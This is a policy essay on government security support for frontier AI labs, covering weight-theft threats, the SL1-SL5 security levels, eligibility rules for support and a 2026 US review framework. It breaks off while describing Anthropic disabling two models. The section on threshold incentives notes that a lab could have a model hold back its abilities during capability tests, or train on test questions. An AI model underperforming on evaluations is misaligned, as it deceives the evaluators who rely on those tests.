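# Government-funded security for AI labs: eligibility, competition and fairness

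## What governments might do to protect AI labs

In recent years a number of researchers, most of them American, have proposed that governments help AI companies defend their models against theft and sabotage by hostile states. The proposals concern frontier developers, or labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whose models match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. This help, or security support, can include money, but the proposals consist mostly of things a company cannot easily buy, such as a break-in test by a state hacking team or a background check that draws on intelligence files.

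Government security help also benefits the developer that receives it. If a government protects one developer but not its competitor, it may be shaping the market as well as defending the country. The size of this effect depends a good deal on the kind of help.

### What there is to protect

Most of the worry concerns the model weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training an AI model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the learned parameters of a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. Some companies, known as open-weight developers, publish their weights for anyone to download. Published weights no longer need protection from theft, but a saboteur could still tamper with the model before its release.

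*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the greater danger is the theft of models that labs have built but not yet released. A thief may also want the methods behind a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

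RAND, a non-profit US research institute, published a five-step scale in 2024 for how well a developer protects its weights, and later proposals have borrowed it. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that the defences ought to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restate the levels, with a rough size for each attack:

| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop | Rough size of the operation |
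|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
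| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition of the top level, SL5, as a security posture that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. "Plausibly" is weaker than "likely", the word RAND uses for the lower four levels. The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical groups include government specialists and security engineers from the labs.

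The proposed SL5 design keeps the weights in enclaves on a network with no connection to the outside world. A physical cap on how much data can leave an enclave is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails. The buildings follow the construction rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding secret material. The design is intended mainly for a lab close to automating its own AI research. The goal is for labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Buildings and specialised chips take years, so a lab that doesn't start preparing until it needs SL5 will not have it in time.

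### Why a lab might spend too little

Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) gives two reasons why companies left to themselves will protect their models less than the country would want. Nevo was also the lead author of the 2024 RAND report that introduced the security levels.

One reason is that a company bears only part of the harm from an attack. Nevo's example is a foreign state that plants a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, and saves it for a war. The company's profits do not suffer until the war comes. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everybody else $18 billion, and a $500 million security measure would cut the chance of theft by five percentage points. The lab would decline the measure because it would save the lab only $100 million on average, even though it would save society as a whole $1 billion, twice its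 price.

The other reason is competition. Heavy security costs money and slows research, so a lab that pays for it falls behind rivals that do not. Every lab might be willing to pay if the others did too, but none will go first.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, rejects the view that labs can be left to secure themselves. The case for that view is that labs already have strong commercial motives to guard their intellectual property, that several have published security frameworks, and that many have the money and experts to carry them out unaided. In response, the report cites former employees who described a lax attitude to security, and notes that nothing binds a lab to its published policy once the policy conflicts with its commercial interest.

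Nevo's own evidence is what labs had promised by 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that might substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI's framework, as Nevo read it, committed the company to no concrete security measures even for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. These commitments are weaker evidence of what labs actually do, since a lab may do more than it promises. The evidence is also dated, as OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer have since contributed to the 2026 draft of the SL5 standard. However, they did so as individuals, and helping to write a standard is far easier than meeting it.

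If Nevo is right about both failures, they justify some kind of government intervention, but not necessarily public funding. A law requiring the same level of security at every lab would solve the competitive problem within one country without public spending, because no domestic rival could gain by doing less. (Foreign rivals could, and Mitch and colleagues raise this worry about China.) The law would also address the uncounted harm, because labs would have to buy the security measures whether or not they paid for themselves.

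The better argument for government support, as opposed to fines, is that labs cannot buy everything SL5 requires. Fining a company would not give it access to classified files on job applicants, for example. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five-tier vetting scheme as the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of a government clearance programme, but leave open whether any private scheme would be enough against the attacker they assume. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect that some measures at the top two levels might be out of reach without government assistance.

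### The forms of support

Nevo's programme is the larger of the two, and much of it is research. DARPA, the US military's research agency, would develop techniques for rewriting insecure software and for proving mathematically that code behaves as intended. With the National Science Foundation, it would also fund chips and server clusters that resist physical attack. Nevo would have US agencies license or release some anti-tamper technology that they have so far kept from industry. The aim is to have the tools ready in case the country needs them, and labs would not have to deploy them all at once.

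Mitch and colleagues discuss standards at greater length. They compared 126 measures from the 2024 RAND report with five existing sets of security standards and found that several had no detailed standard, including monitoring interactions with the weights and trying to smuggle out one's own weights as a test. They propose that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fill the gaps, but concede that its consultations may be too slow for the industry.

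Both works recommend sharing intelligence. Agencies could tell labs which states are targeting them and how those states operate, either by giving clearances to selected employees or by issuing "tearlines", short declassified extracts that hide the source. Past efforts have a mixed record. Someone from industry told the RAND team that the government shares too many technical details that firms can find themselves, and too little of the broader assessment that would help an executive decide what to spend. Sending more bulletins to more people would not fix this problem.

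Penetration tests are staged attacks that look for weaknesses before a real attacker finds them. Labs already run their own or hire outside firms. Government teams can add classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services work, and they can test for longer. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, once spent eight months inside a federal agency's systems, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. Nevo wants the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to lead a "live-fire" exercise every quarter, with permitted methods including unpublished software flaws and physical intrusion. Mitch and colleagues expect some labs to balk at letting government hackers into their networks, and suggest beginning with joint exercises in which the lab's defenders know what the testers are doing.

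The government could vet lab staff in a few ways. It could extend full security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, but only US citizens are eligible, and AI research relies heavily on people born abroad. It could run a lighter investigation and leave the hiring decision to the lab, though this arrangement would need new legal authority. Or it could check names against its databases and return a pass or a fail, much as it does for workers at American ports.

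Data centres are by far the most expensive item, at a cost Nevo estimates in the tens of billions of dollars. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones, then full-scale SL5 facilities. The government would own them and run them through partnerships with companies, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. The pilot sites could also house a model in an emergency, if it proved after training to be too important to leave where it was.

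Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches and rank voluntary collaboration last on the level of security achieved. It addresses only certain problems and covers only the firms that choose to take part, but it burdens the industry least.

### General and selective support

General support produces results that any developer may use, while selective support reaches only named or qualifying firms. Economists sort goods by asking whether the supplier can exclude anyone and whether one person's use leaves less for others, and the same two questions work well for the measures above. Neither Nevo nor Mitch and colleagues sort the measures this way, so the answers in the table are inferences from what they write about each one.

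| Form of support | Can the government keep a firm out? | Does one firm's use leave less for others? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research and tools | No | No | General |
| Published standards and guidance | No | No | General |
| Threat intelligence and classified guidance | Yes, through clearances | Very little | Selective |
| Penetration tests by state teams | Yes | Yes | Selective |
| Staff vetting | Yes | Yes | Selective |
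| Government-owned secure data centres | Yes | Yes | Selective |

The resources in the lower rows are scarce. Mitch and colleagues report that military penetration-testing teams are in high demand across the Defense Department but struggle to recruit and keep staff, and that CISA's team shrank in early 2025. The agency that investigates people for clearances already has a substantial backlog. A team of state hackers cannot spend the same week at two labs, and an SL5 data centre has a limited number of racks.

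Intelligence is unusual because sharing it with another lab doesn't use it up. A warning about a foreign hacking group is just as useful after a second lab reads it, so scarcity gives the government little reason to exclude that lab. The government might still exclude it to protect secrecy, since every extra reader could leak the warning. That can be a sound reason, but the government can often share a tearline instead, which is a version with the sensitive details removed. An excluded lab could therefore fairly ask for more explanation than it could when testers are fully booked.

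Government support affects competition between labs mainly when it is selective. Suppose two developers are of similar size, and a large customer will buy only from a supplier at SL4. If NIST publishes a good standard, both can use it and neither gains on the other. If a state team spends three months finding one developer's weaknesses and helping to close them, that developer may win the contract with a product no better than its rival's. General support is not perfectly neutral, because a large company can act on a long standard more easily than a small one can, but the government does not choose which company benefits.

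Government support can also change from general to selective, or the reverse. Research becomes selective if the agency that paid for it classifies the results or licenses them to only a few firms, which is a real possibility for anti-tamper technology. A classified list of weaknesses found at one lab becomes general once somebody removes the names and publishes it. The NSA and CISA did something similar in 2023, when they issued a joint advisory on the most common mistakes their teams had found in large organisations.

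### What exists in December 2026

The US government publishes guidance for labs and has ordered its agencies to offer them services. There is little sign that it pays directly for labs' own security.

The U.S. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year and often includes AI provisions. In the latest to become law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) directs the NSA's director to publish guidance on defending AI technology from theft by hostile states. The director may work with companies that volunteer, and may provide computing resources for the purpose. The section contains no grants. It lets the director choose whether to share the guidance at classified or unclassified levels, so the guidance could be either general or selective support. The NSA has published related material openly, including March 2026 guidance on AI supply chain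 risks, which CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises.

Section 1513 of the same act requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for AI systems and apply it to contractors that develop or host them, after weighing the benefits against the harm of slowing AI development, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The House and Senate drafts of the following year's act, as the paper describes them in July 2026, cover matters such as autonomous weapons, procurement and AI incident reporting. An amendment offered in the House that June (U.S. House, 2026) would have officials study a possible high-security project, led by the department, to build artificial general intelligence, and plan how to protect the weights of advanced systems.

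The main federal bill on frontier AI, the U.S. Congress' bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would impose obligations on developers without helping with the cost. It went to committee in the House on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the cybersecurity of their weights, and undergo an independent audit every year. Each violation of these provisions would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The summary lists no money for security. If the bill passed and its minimum requirements for weight security were demanding, it would be an unfunded mandate, meaning a legal duty to reach a level of security without public funding.

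Nevo would involve the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that deals with AI companies, in hardware testing and in the feasibility study for a secure data centre. The Center's role so far looks closer to general support. In October 2026 it joined the NSA (2026) and other agencies in publishing advice on managing AI-related incidents, apparently under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also co-signed NSA guidance. It is unclear whether the British government helps pay for any particular developer's security.

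The White House has gone furthest towards selective support. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships may cover threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting, data-centre security, and research that the private sector cannot undertake alone. Apart from the government-owned SL5 facilities, this is most of what Nevo and the RAND team had asked for. The memorandum itself provides no money, so everything in it depends on funds that Congress appropriates, and no company can sue for a place in the partnerships.

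It is also unclear who would do the work. CISA has a large role in both Nevo's plan and RAND's, but it was missing from the government's newest AI security project in October (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging the government, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to treat the labs' security as a national responsibility rather than a business decision left to the labs.

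The memorandum requires that a company be willing and that the technology be among America's "most cutting-edge", but it has no eligibility rule for deciding which developers receive selective support. Executive Order 14409, also of June 2026, provides for a threshold that singles out the most capable models, through a classified process, but the memorandum does not refer to it. An agency with more willing companies than testers would have to decide for itself how to choose among the companies.

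## Who would qualify for support

An agency choosing among labs could draw on how governments have picked firms for comparable help and on researchers' proposals for deciding which AI developers to regulate. These sources suggest seven possible eligibility rules: training compute, tested capability, a government contract, certified compliance, designation as critical, open application and a contest. Most of these rules were designed for other purposes, such as protecting the government's own data, and not all of them transfer well.

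A large American lab with a well-known model would satisfy most of the rules. The rules give different results for less typical developers.

One candidate is Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded with three colleagues in August 2026. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reports 43 staff, $1.2 billion from investors and more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve the company's models and infrastructure. The company has not released a model, but a spy might well find methods there worth stealing.

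Another is a hypothetical lab that trains a model with slightly less computing power than an official limit, then makes it much more capable through further training or better tools. Foreign ownership raises a different problem. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, so to the British government it is a foreign-owned lab, though few people would put it in the same class as the subsidiary of a firm from a hostile state. Finally, some labs rent all their computing from a large cloud company, so their weights are stored in that company's buildings. Discovery Loop may be close to this. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, is an investor and is supplying computing for at least the first year.

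### Training compute

The simplest eligibility rule is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Mitch and colleagues use this measure in SAFE-AI, their hypothetical plan for compulsory security standards. Labs would report their own figures to a regulator, and a five-member board would set the limits. The tiers below are only illustrative.

| Tier | Operations used in training | Main requirements |
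|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | More than 10²⁶ | Defences against state attackers, regular audits, penetration tests by government teams |
| 2 (medium risk) | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Baseline standards and a yearly audit |
| 3 (low risk) | Fewer than 10²³ | Registration and baseline standards, which the lab certifies for itself |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold for the top tier.

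Mitch and colleagues designed these tiers to assign duties, not benefits, though a duty can also be a benefit. Under SAFE-AI, a Tier 1 lab must undergo penetration tests, and the regulator sees the results. The plan would draw its testers from the NSA and CISA, whose teams already provide free services to defence contractors.

The main advantage of a compute rule is that it can be applied before training. Belfield concedes that it would be more direct to regulate by what a model can do, but points out that developers often learn this only after training, when a thief could already have taken the model. A lab knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, which helps because security support can take years to prepare.

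Belfield also argues that labs that train very large models tend to have plenty of money, so they can afford to comply with regulation. That is a good reason to put duties on them, but a poor one to give them priority for public help, at least for anything they could buy themselves.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Belfield expected governments to raise it over time so that it covered only a few systems, and thought a single training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which is 2,000 times the top SAFE-AI threshold of 10²⁶. If that threshold stayed the same, the top tier would probably fill up with labs some way behind the frontier, all asking for the same few testers.

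Discovery Loop would get nothing under this rule until it trained a large model. Whether the lab just under the line qualifies depends on what counts as training. Suppose it uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations in a first training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ later to improve the model's reasoning. If the regulator counts both, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the lab is in Tier 1. If the regulator counts only the first run, the lab is in Tier 2. Better tools, or more time to work on each problem, can make a model more capable without adding to the total.

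### Tested capability

A government could instead support the developers whose models perform best or show the most dangerous abilities in tests run by official evaluators. The American threshold for a covered frontier model also relies on such tests, although the benchmarks may be classified.

Testing a model's capabilities gives a better measure of what a thief would gain than counting the compute used to train it. Tests would identify a lab that falls below the compute threshold, provided someone retests its model after each big improvement. They also work equally well whether the lab owns or rents its computers.

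Model evaluations come late, because a lab can't be tested until it has a model, and once the model is finished the lab already has weights to lose. Testing an unreleased model can also add to the danger by giving more people access to it, unless the evaluators work inside the lab's own systems. And a model's test results are a poor guide to the value of the methods behind it. A small team could discover a much cheaper way to train models, try it on a modest scale, and score badly despite having a method that a foreign lab would very much want.

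### A government contract

The NSA already offers some companies free security services. According to the agency's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* (DIB stands for "defense industrial base"), a company qualifies if it has an active contract with the Department of War, as prime contractor or subcontractor, or access to the department's non-public information. The agency describes this as a very low barrier, and enrolment can take under half an hour.

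Members get a filter that blocks malicious websites, a search for weak points in their internet-facing systems, unpublished NSA threat intelligence, and automated penetration tests. The department pays for all of it to protect its own information on contractors' networks. A lab with a defence contract could presumably sign up today, though these services are modest compared with what Nevo proposes for SL5.

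The contract test is quick to apply to AI labs and hard to dispute, but it does not measure the value of a lab's research. A small subcontractor that makes aircraft parts qualifies. Discovery Loop would not qualify, however valuable its research became, unless it won defence work or otherwise got access to the department's information. The NSA's AI Security Center has a broader mission, to defend the nation's AI together with industry and academia, but its public description of that mission includes no criteria for which companies may take part.

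A lab can also lose government work for reasons unrelated to theft, as Anthropic did in 2026. The company refused to drop its contractual bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March, the Secretary of War declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

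In August, a California judge called the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). It is unclear whether Anthropic still has a subcontract or some other access that would satisfy the NSA's rule. Its weights are no less worth stealing because of the dispute, and if the government used contracts alone to decide who qualifies, it could leave one of the country's most attractive targets without help.

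### Certified compliance

Under this rule, a lab would first have to pass a security audit. Mitch and colleagues outline a suitable process in SecureAI, their plan for authorising developers whose models federal agencies use. The plan would extend FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

The programme office would first set a security level based on how agencies planned to use the model. An accredited outside assessor would then test the lab's security, the lab would submit a detailed plan, and the office would decide whether to authorise it. Authorisation might last two years, with regular scans and audits during that time, and the office could suspend or revoke it. Under the RAND plan, the reward is federal business, to which a government could add security support.

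A lab would have to reach the top SecureAI level to qualify for support, but that level requires the equivalent of SL5, which labs may be unable to reach without help. A lower entry requirement would avoid this problem. For example, a lab that had already reached SL3 could qualify for help in reaching SL4. Requiring SL3 first has some merit, because a state hacking team would be wasted on a lab that has not yet fixed the problems an ordinary consultant would find.

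The SecureAI levels themselves would need replacing, because they depend on what the customer does with the model. The same model needs the equivalent of SL1 to SL3 if it handles personnel records, but SL5 if it analyses top-secret intelligence. A foreign state has the same reason to steal the weights whichever agency uses them.

When a lab rents its computing, an agency could wrongly conclude from the cloud company's security certificate that the lab is secure too. Mitch and colleagues note that several frontier models reach federal agencies through government-approved cloud services, so developers can serve those agencies without applying the full set of security controls to the environments where they build the models.

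### Designation as critical

A government could estimate how much damage an attack on a lab would do to the country, instead of looking at the lab's size or customers. The United States has done this for other industries since 2013, when President Obama signed *Executive Order 13636* (Federal Register, 2013). Section 9 of the order requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to list infrastructure where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects" on public health or safety, the economy or national security.

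The benefits of being on the list resemble what the labs want. According to the *Notice of Completion of Notification of Cyber-Dependent Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2014), listed operators can ask for faster security clearances, which may give them access to classified threat information, and may get priority for technical help from agencies. The department deliberately set a higher bar for the list than American law sets for critical infrastructure, requiring that the loss of the infrastructure have a "catastrophic" effect rather than a "debilitating" one.

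The list fits AI labs badly, partly because the order forbids the Secretary to include commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. A chatbot, or a model that businesses rent by the month, looks a lot like one or the other. A lawyer might argue that the Secretary could list a lab's data centre instead of its model.

The other, more fundamental difficulty is that the department's criteria were about whether an incident could incapacitate the infrastructure, as an attack on a power station might. Theft of model weights doesn't do this, because the lab keeps its copy and its customers notice no interruption. The harm comes later, from whatever the thief does with the model. Sabotage would fit the criteria better.

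The newer American list has the same gap. A 2024 presidential memorandum called for a list of "systemically important entities", which would essentially replace the Section 9 list, according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024). CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* explains that entities qualify because their "disruption or malfunction" could cause cascading national harm. Before using either list for AI labs, a government would need to add to the criteria the harm that follows when an adversary gets a working copy of a model.

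Designation can also cover a whole industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a Washington non-profit, wants the President to make AI a critical infrastructure sector alongside the existing 16. Its definition includes model weights, frontier labs, data centres and chip makers, so it would cover both a lab and the cloud company it rents from. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), the change would give the industry access to a range of federal services.

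But a sector of that size would still need a way to rank its members. CISA has had to do this with the existing sectors, and by November 2026 it had chosen about 100 companies for targeted talks on improving their security (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*).

### Open applications and contests

A government could also let developers apply for support and give priority to small ones. Britain's Secure Innovation security reviews work roughly this way. Small and medium-sized technology firms can apply for a review by an approved adviser, and the government pays most of the cost. The NSA does something similar for small defence contractors, offering automated penetration tests that take no expertise to run. The software can simulate an attack by an outsider or a disloyal insider, and it repeats the attack after the firm has made a repair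 to check whether the repair worked.

This rule suits Discovery Loop and other newcomers better than the other rules do. It works because the help is cheap and does not tie up a state hacking team. Giving small firms priority for the hacking team would be much harder to defend, since the labs with the most dangerous models would be served last. The size limit can also mislead, because Discovery Loop is small by headcount, with 43 employees, but very large by money, with $1.2 billion.

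South Korea has used a contest to allocate government support, though mainly for computing power and other help with building models rather than for security. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to develop national AI models, and planned to eliminate some at regular intervals. At the first review, in January 2026, the ministry gave up to 40 points for benchmark results, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for users' assessments. It also required the models to be the teams' own work.

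NC AI was eliminated because of its score. Naver Cloud was eliminated because its model used a component from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Critics had also accused Upstage of copying from a Chinese model, but Upstage denied it and passed the review. Much of the argument was about how much a team could borrow and still claim to have built a model "from scratch". The ministry then reopened the competition for one more place, which a smaller company, Motif Technologies, won.

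A contest makes sense when a government wants to build a few strong national developers, but less sense for security, because a losing lab may still have a model worth stealing. Naver's weights, for example, were no less valuable to a spy after Naver lost. However, a contest can judge a team by its people and plans, which would give a lab with excellent researchers but no model a chance of support.

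### How the rules treat the difficult cases

The table shows how each rule would apply to the four developers. The entries are inferences from how the rules work, since no government has yet applied most of them to AI security.

| Rule | New lab with no released model | Lab just under the compute line | Foreign-owned lab | Lab that rents all its computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fails until its first large training run | Fails, unless later training counts | Passes | Passes, if the count follows the developer |
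| Tested capability | Fails until it has a model to test | Passes, if somebody retests the model | Passes | Passes |
| Government contract | Passes only with a contract or access to department information | Same test, whatever its model can do | May pass, but classified work is harder to get | Passes if the lab itself has the contract or access |
| Certified compliance | Could pass an audit of its premises, but not of a finished model | Passes if its security is good enough | May pass | Needs an audit of both the lab and the cloud company |
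| Designation as critical | Probably fails, as little depends on it yet | Depends on the harm an attack would do | May pass | The cloud company may qualify more easily than the lab |
| Open application | Passes | Passes if small enough | Depends on the scheme's residence rules | Passes |
| Contest | Could win on its team and plans | Could win | Probably fails if the aim is a national champion | Could win |

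Foreign ownership is the most awkward issue. Rules based on compute or capability don't cover who owns a lab, so a government using either would need a separate ownership test. Otherwise, it might send its best hackers to help a company controlled by a state it is worried about. Mitch and colleagues found no detailed standard for vetting a lab's investors and other people with influence over it. A flat ban on foreign owners would be simple, but it would exclude companies from allied countries and might leave valuable models on the government's own territory unprotected. A better test would be whether the owner's home state could demand access to the model weights or the testers' findings.

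When a lab rents servers from a cloud company, the problem is mostly deciding whom to help. The cloud company controls the building and the servers, while the lab controls its staff and much of its software. If the government helps only one of them, attackers will find it easier to get in through the other.

No single rule gives a sensible answer in every row, and it may be a mistake to look for one. The low-cost services could go to any legitimate developer that applied. For the scarce ones, an agency could estimate how much harm a theft would do and how much its help would reduce the chance of one, using compute and test results as evidence but not as strict requirements. Mitch and colleagues observe that there are few frontier developers compared with the thousands of firms in some regulated industries, so judging each case individually is at least practical. This approach would let the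 agency consider a lab like Discovery Loop before the lab had trained a large model. It would also give officials a lot of discretion, which is the usual reason for preferring a numerical threshold.

### Opposite incentives at the threshold

Labs can game a numerical threshold by changing their behaviour to land on the side they prefer. Their preference depends on what the government uses the threshold for.

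Suppose a lab plans to train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below a threshold of 10²⁶, and each extra 10²⁵ operations costs $10 million. If crossing the threshold brings $40 million of legal duties, the lab has a good reason to stay below it, and a rival that had planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations might trim its run to get under. If crossing it instead brings $40 million worth of free testing and vetting, the first lab will spend a little over $10 million on training it doesn't need and come out almost $30 million ahead. The public will then have paid to protect a lab that qualified only because of that unneeded training.

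The same thing happens with tests of capability, but there the benefit rule may work better than the duty rule, because it is generally easier to fake weakness than strength. A lab that wants to avoid duties can hold back a model's abilities during the test, and an evaluator may have trouble noticing. A lab that wants help has reason to show the model at its best. It can still cheat by training the model on the test questions, but evaluators can guard against that by keeping some questions secret.

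A government might try to cancel out the two incentives by attaching both the duties and the support to the same line. If the duties cost $40 million and the support was worth $40 million, the lab in the example would have no reason to move. But the duties would cost some labs more than others. Suppose they would cost a careful lab only $10 million, because it already does most of what they require, and a careless lab $80 million. If the support is worth $40 million to each, the careful lab gains $30 million by crossing the line, while the careless one would lose $40 million and so stays below it, with neither the duties nor the support. This problem would be smaller if the support were worth more to the lab with worse security, as it might well be.

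Smaller steps between tiers reduce the temptation for labs to manipulate the evidence used to classify them. Under SAFE-AI, a lab that exceeds the Tier 1 threshold by one per cent jumps from a yearly audit in Tier 2 to defences against foreign states. Support could instead increase as a lab approaches the threshold, starting with advice and threat briefings and adding the scarce services later. Using several kinds of evidence would also help, since a lab would find it harder to manipulate its compute, its test results and an official's estimate of harm together.

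### Safeguards for the decision

Any of these rules will produce some wrong decisions, and a lab denied support needs a way to find out why and to object. The Section 9 list is a useful precedent for this, even though its criteria don't fit AI very well.

The 2013 order requires "consistent, objective criteria". The Department of Homeland Security discussed its criteria with companies and trade associations before using them, and confidentially notified the operators it had chosen. A government could do the same for labs, publishing the criteria but keeping the names of the chosen labs secret if it feared giving spies a list of targets. South Korea's trouble over the meaning of "from scratch" shows that how criteria are defined matters as much as which criteria are chosen. The United States has not published its 2026 threshold, so an outside lab cannot work out how far it is from qualifying.

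Firms that miss out most need to know why, but the Section 9 process explained the basis for its decisions to the operators on its list. The others had only a 2014 Federal Register notice, which stated that anyone the department had not contacted was not on the list. A proposal before the House Rules Committee (2022) would have given designated firms an explanation within 30 days of joining or leaving a similar list, and would have capped that list at 200 entities, at least for the first four years. A cap makes reasons more important, because the firm in 201st place may hardly differ from the one in 200th. For an AI lab, even a short answer would help, such as "your model scored below the line" or "we had no testers free this quarter".

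Under the Section 9 process, firms could ask for reconsideration whether or not they were on the list, and were promised a written answer with reasons. However, an official in the same department made the decision, based only on new information. A firm that thought the department had misjudged the old information had no obvious way to appeal. An independent reviewer with a security clearance would be fairer, particularly where the government's evidence is secret.

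The process was also slow by the standards of AI. The department had 30 days to ask for missing documents, the firm had up to 60 days to send them, and the department had another 30 days to confirm that the file was complete. These steps could take 120 days, about as long as Discovery Loop took to go from its founding to a $1.2 billion funding round. The notice set no deadline for the decision itself. A firm that was refused could not reapply until the next annual review.

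Regular review is still worthwhile, because lists of this kind go out of date. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, looked at another federal programme for ranking critical infrastructure and found that nearly all the federal and state officials it spoke to doubted the programme's usefulness. One complaint was that it did not account for cyberattacks.

For AI labs, a yearly review should probably be the minimum. A major new model, a change of owner or a move to another cloud company could each trigger an extra one. Officials would also have to take labs off the list, or firms that once had a leading model would gradually take up the scarce services. They would need to check what a departing lab still holds, though, since a developer that has fallen behind its rivals can still have weights or methods that a hostile state would want.

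## The unpublished US framework of 2026

The US government has already had to choose which AI companies to work with on a security programme it set up under Executive Order 14409. The programme covers official review of new models and early access to them, but does not pay for labs to protect their weights. It is still the closest real example of US officials choosing AI firms on security grounds, and much of the criticism of it would also apply to government-funded security for labs.

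### What the order provides for

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a test and a framework.

The test is a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The agencies set a threshold, and the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are above it and therefore count as covered frontier models. The test measures the harm a model could do to other people's computers, not how much a foreign state would like to steal the model or how well the developer guards it.

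The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to select "trusted partners", who receive the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as ending when the public gets it. The government therefore gets access first, then the partners, then everyone else. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

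The trusted partners are organisations that use models but need not develop them. One purpose of the early access is to protect critical infrastructure. A bank, for example, might use the model to find its own weak points before criminals can use the same model to attack it. The head start could also be worth money, and the order contains no criteria for deciding who gets it.

Section 3 of the order ends with a clause stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Elsewhere, the order mentions grants once, for applicants developing AI tools that detect software flaws.

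The order also created a clearinghouse, launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE, where agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The government did not name the companies taking part or publish their terms, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over the secrecy. The clearinghouse might help a lab that runs the repaired software, as it might any other user.

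### Anthropic's withdrawal and OpenAI's delay

The government intervened in two model releases before finishing the framework. On 12 June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off all foreign nationals, anywhere in the world, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every user, presumably because it could not sort its customers by nationality in that time.

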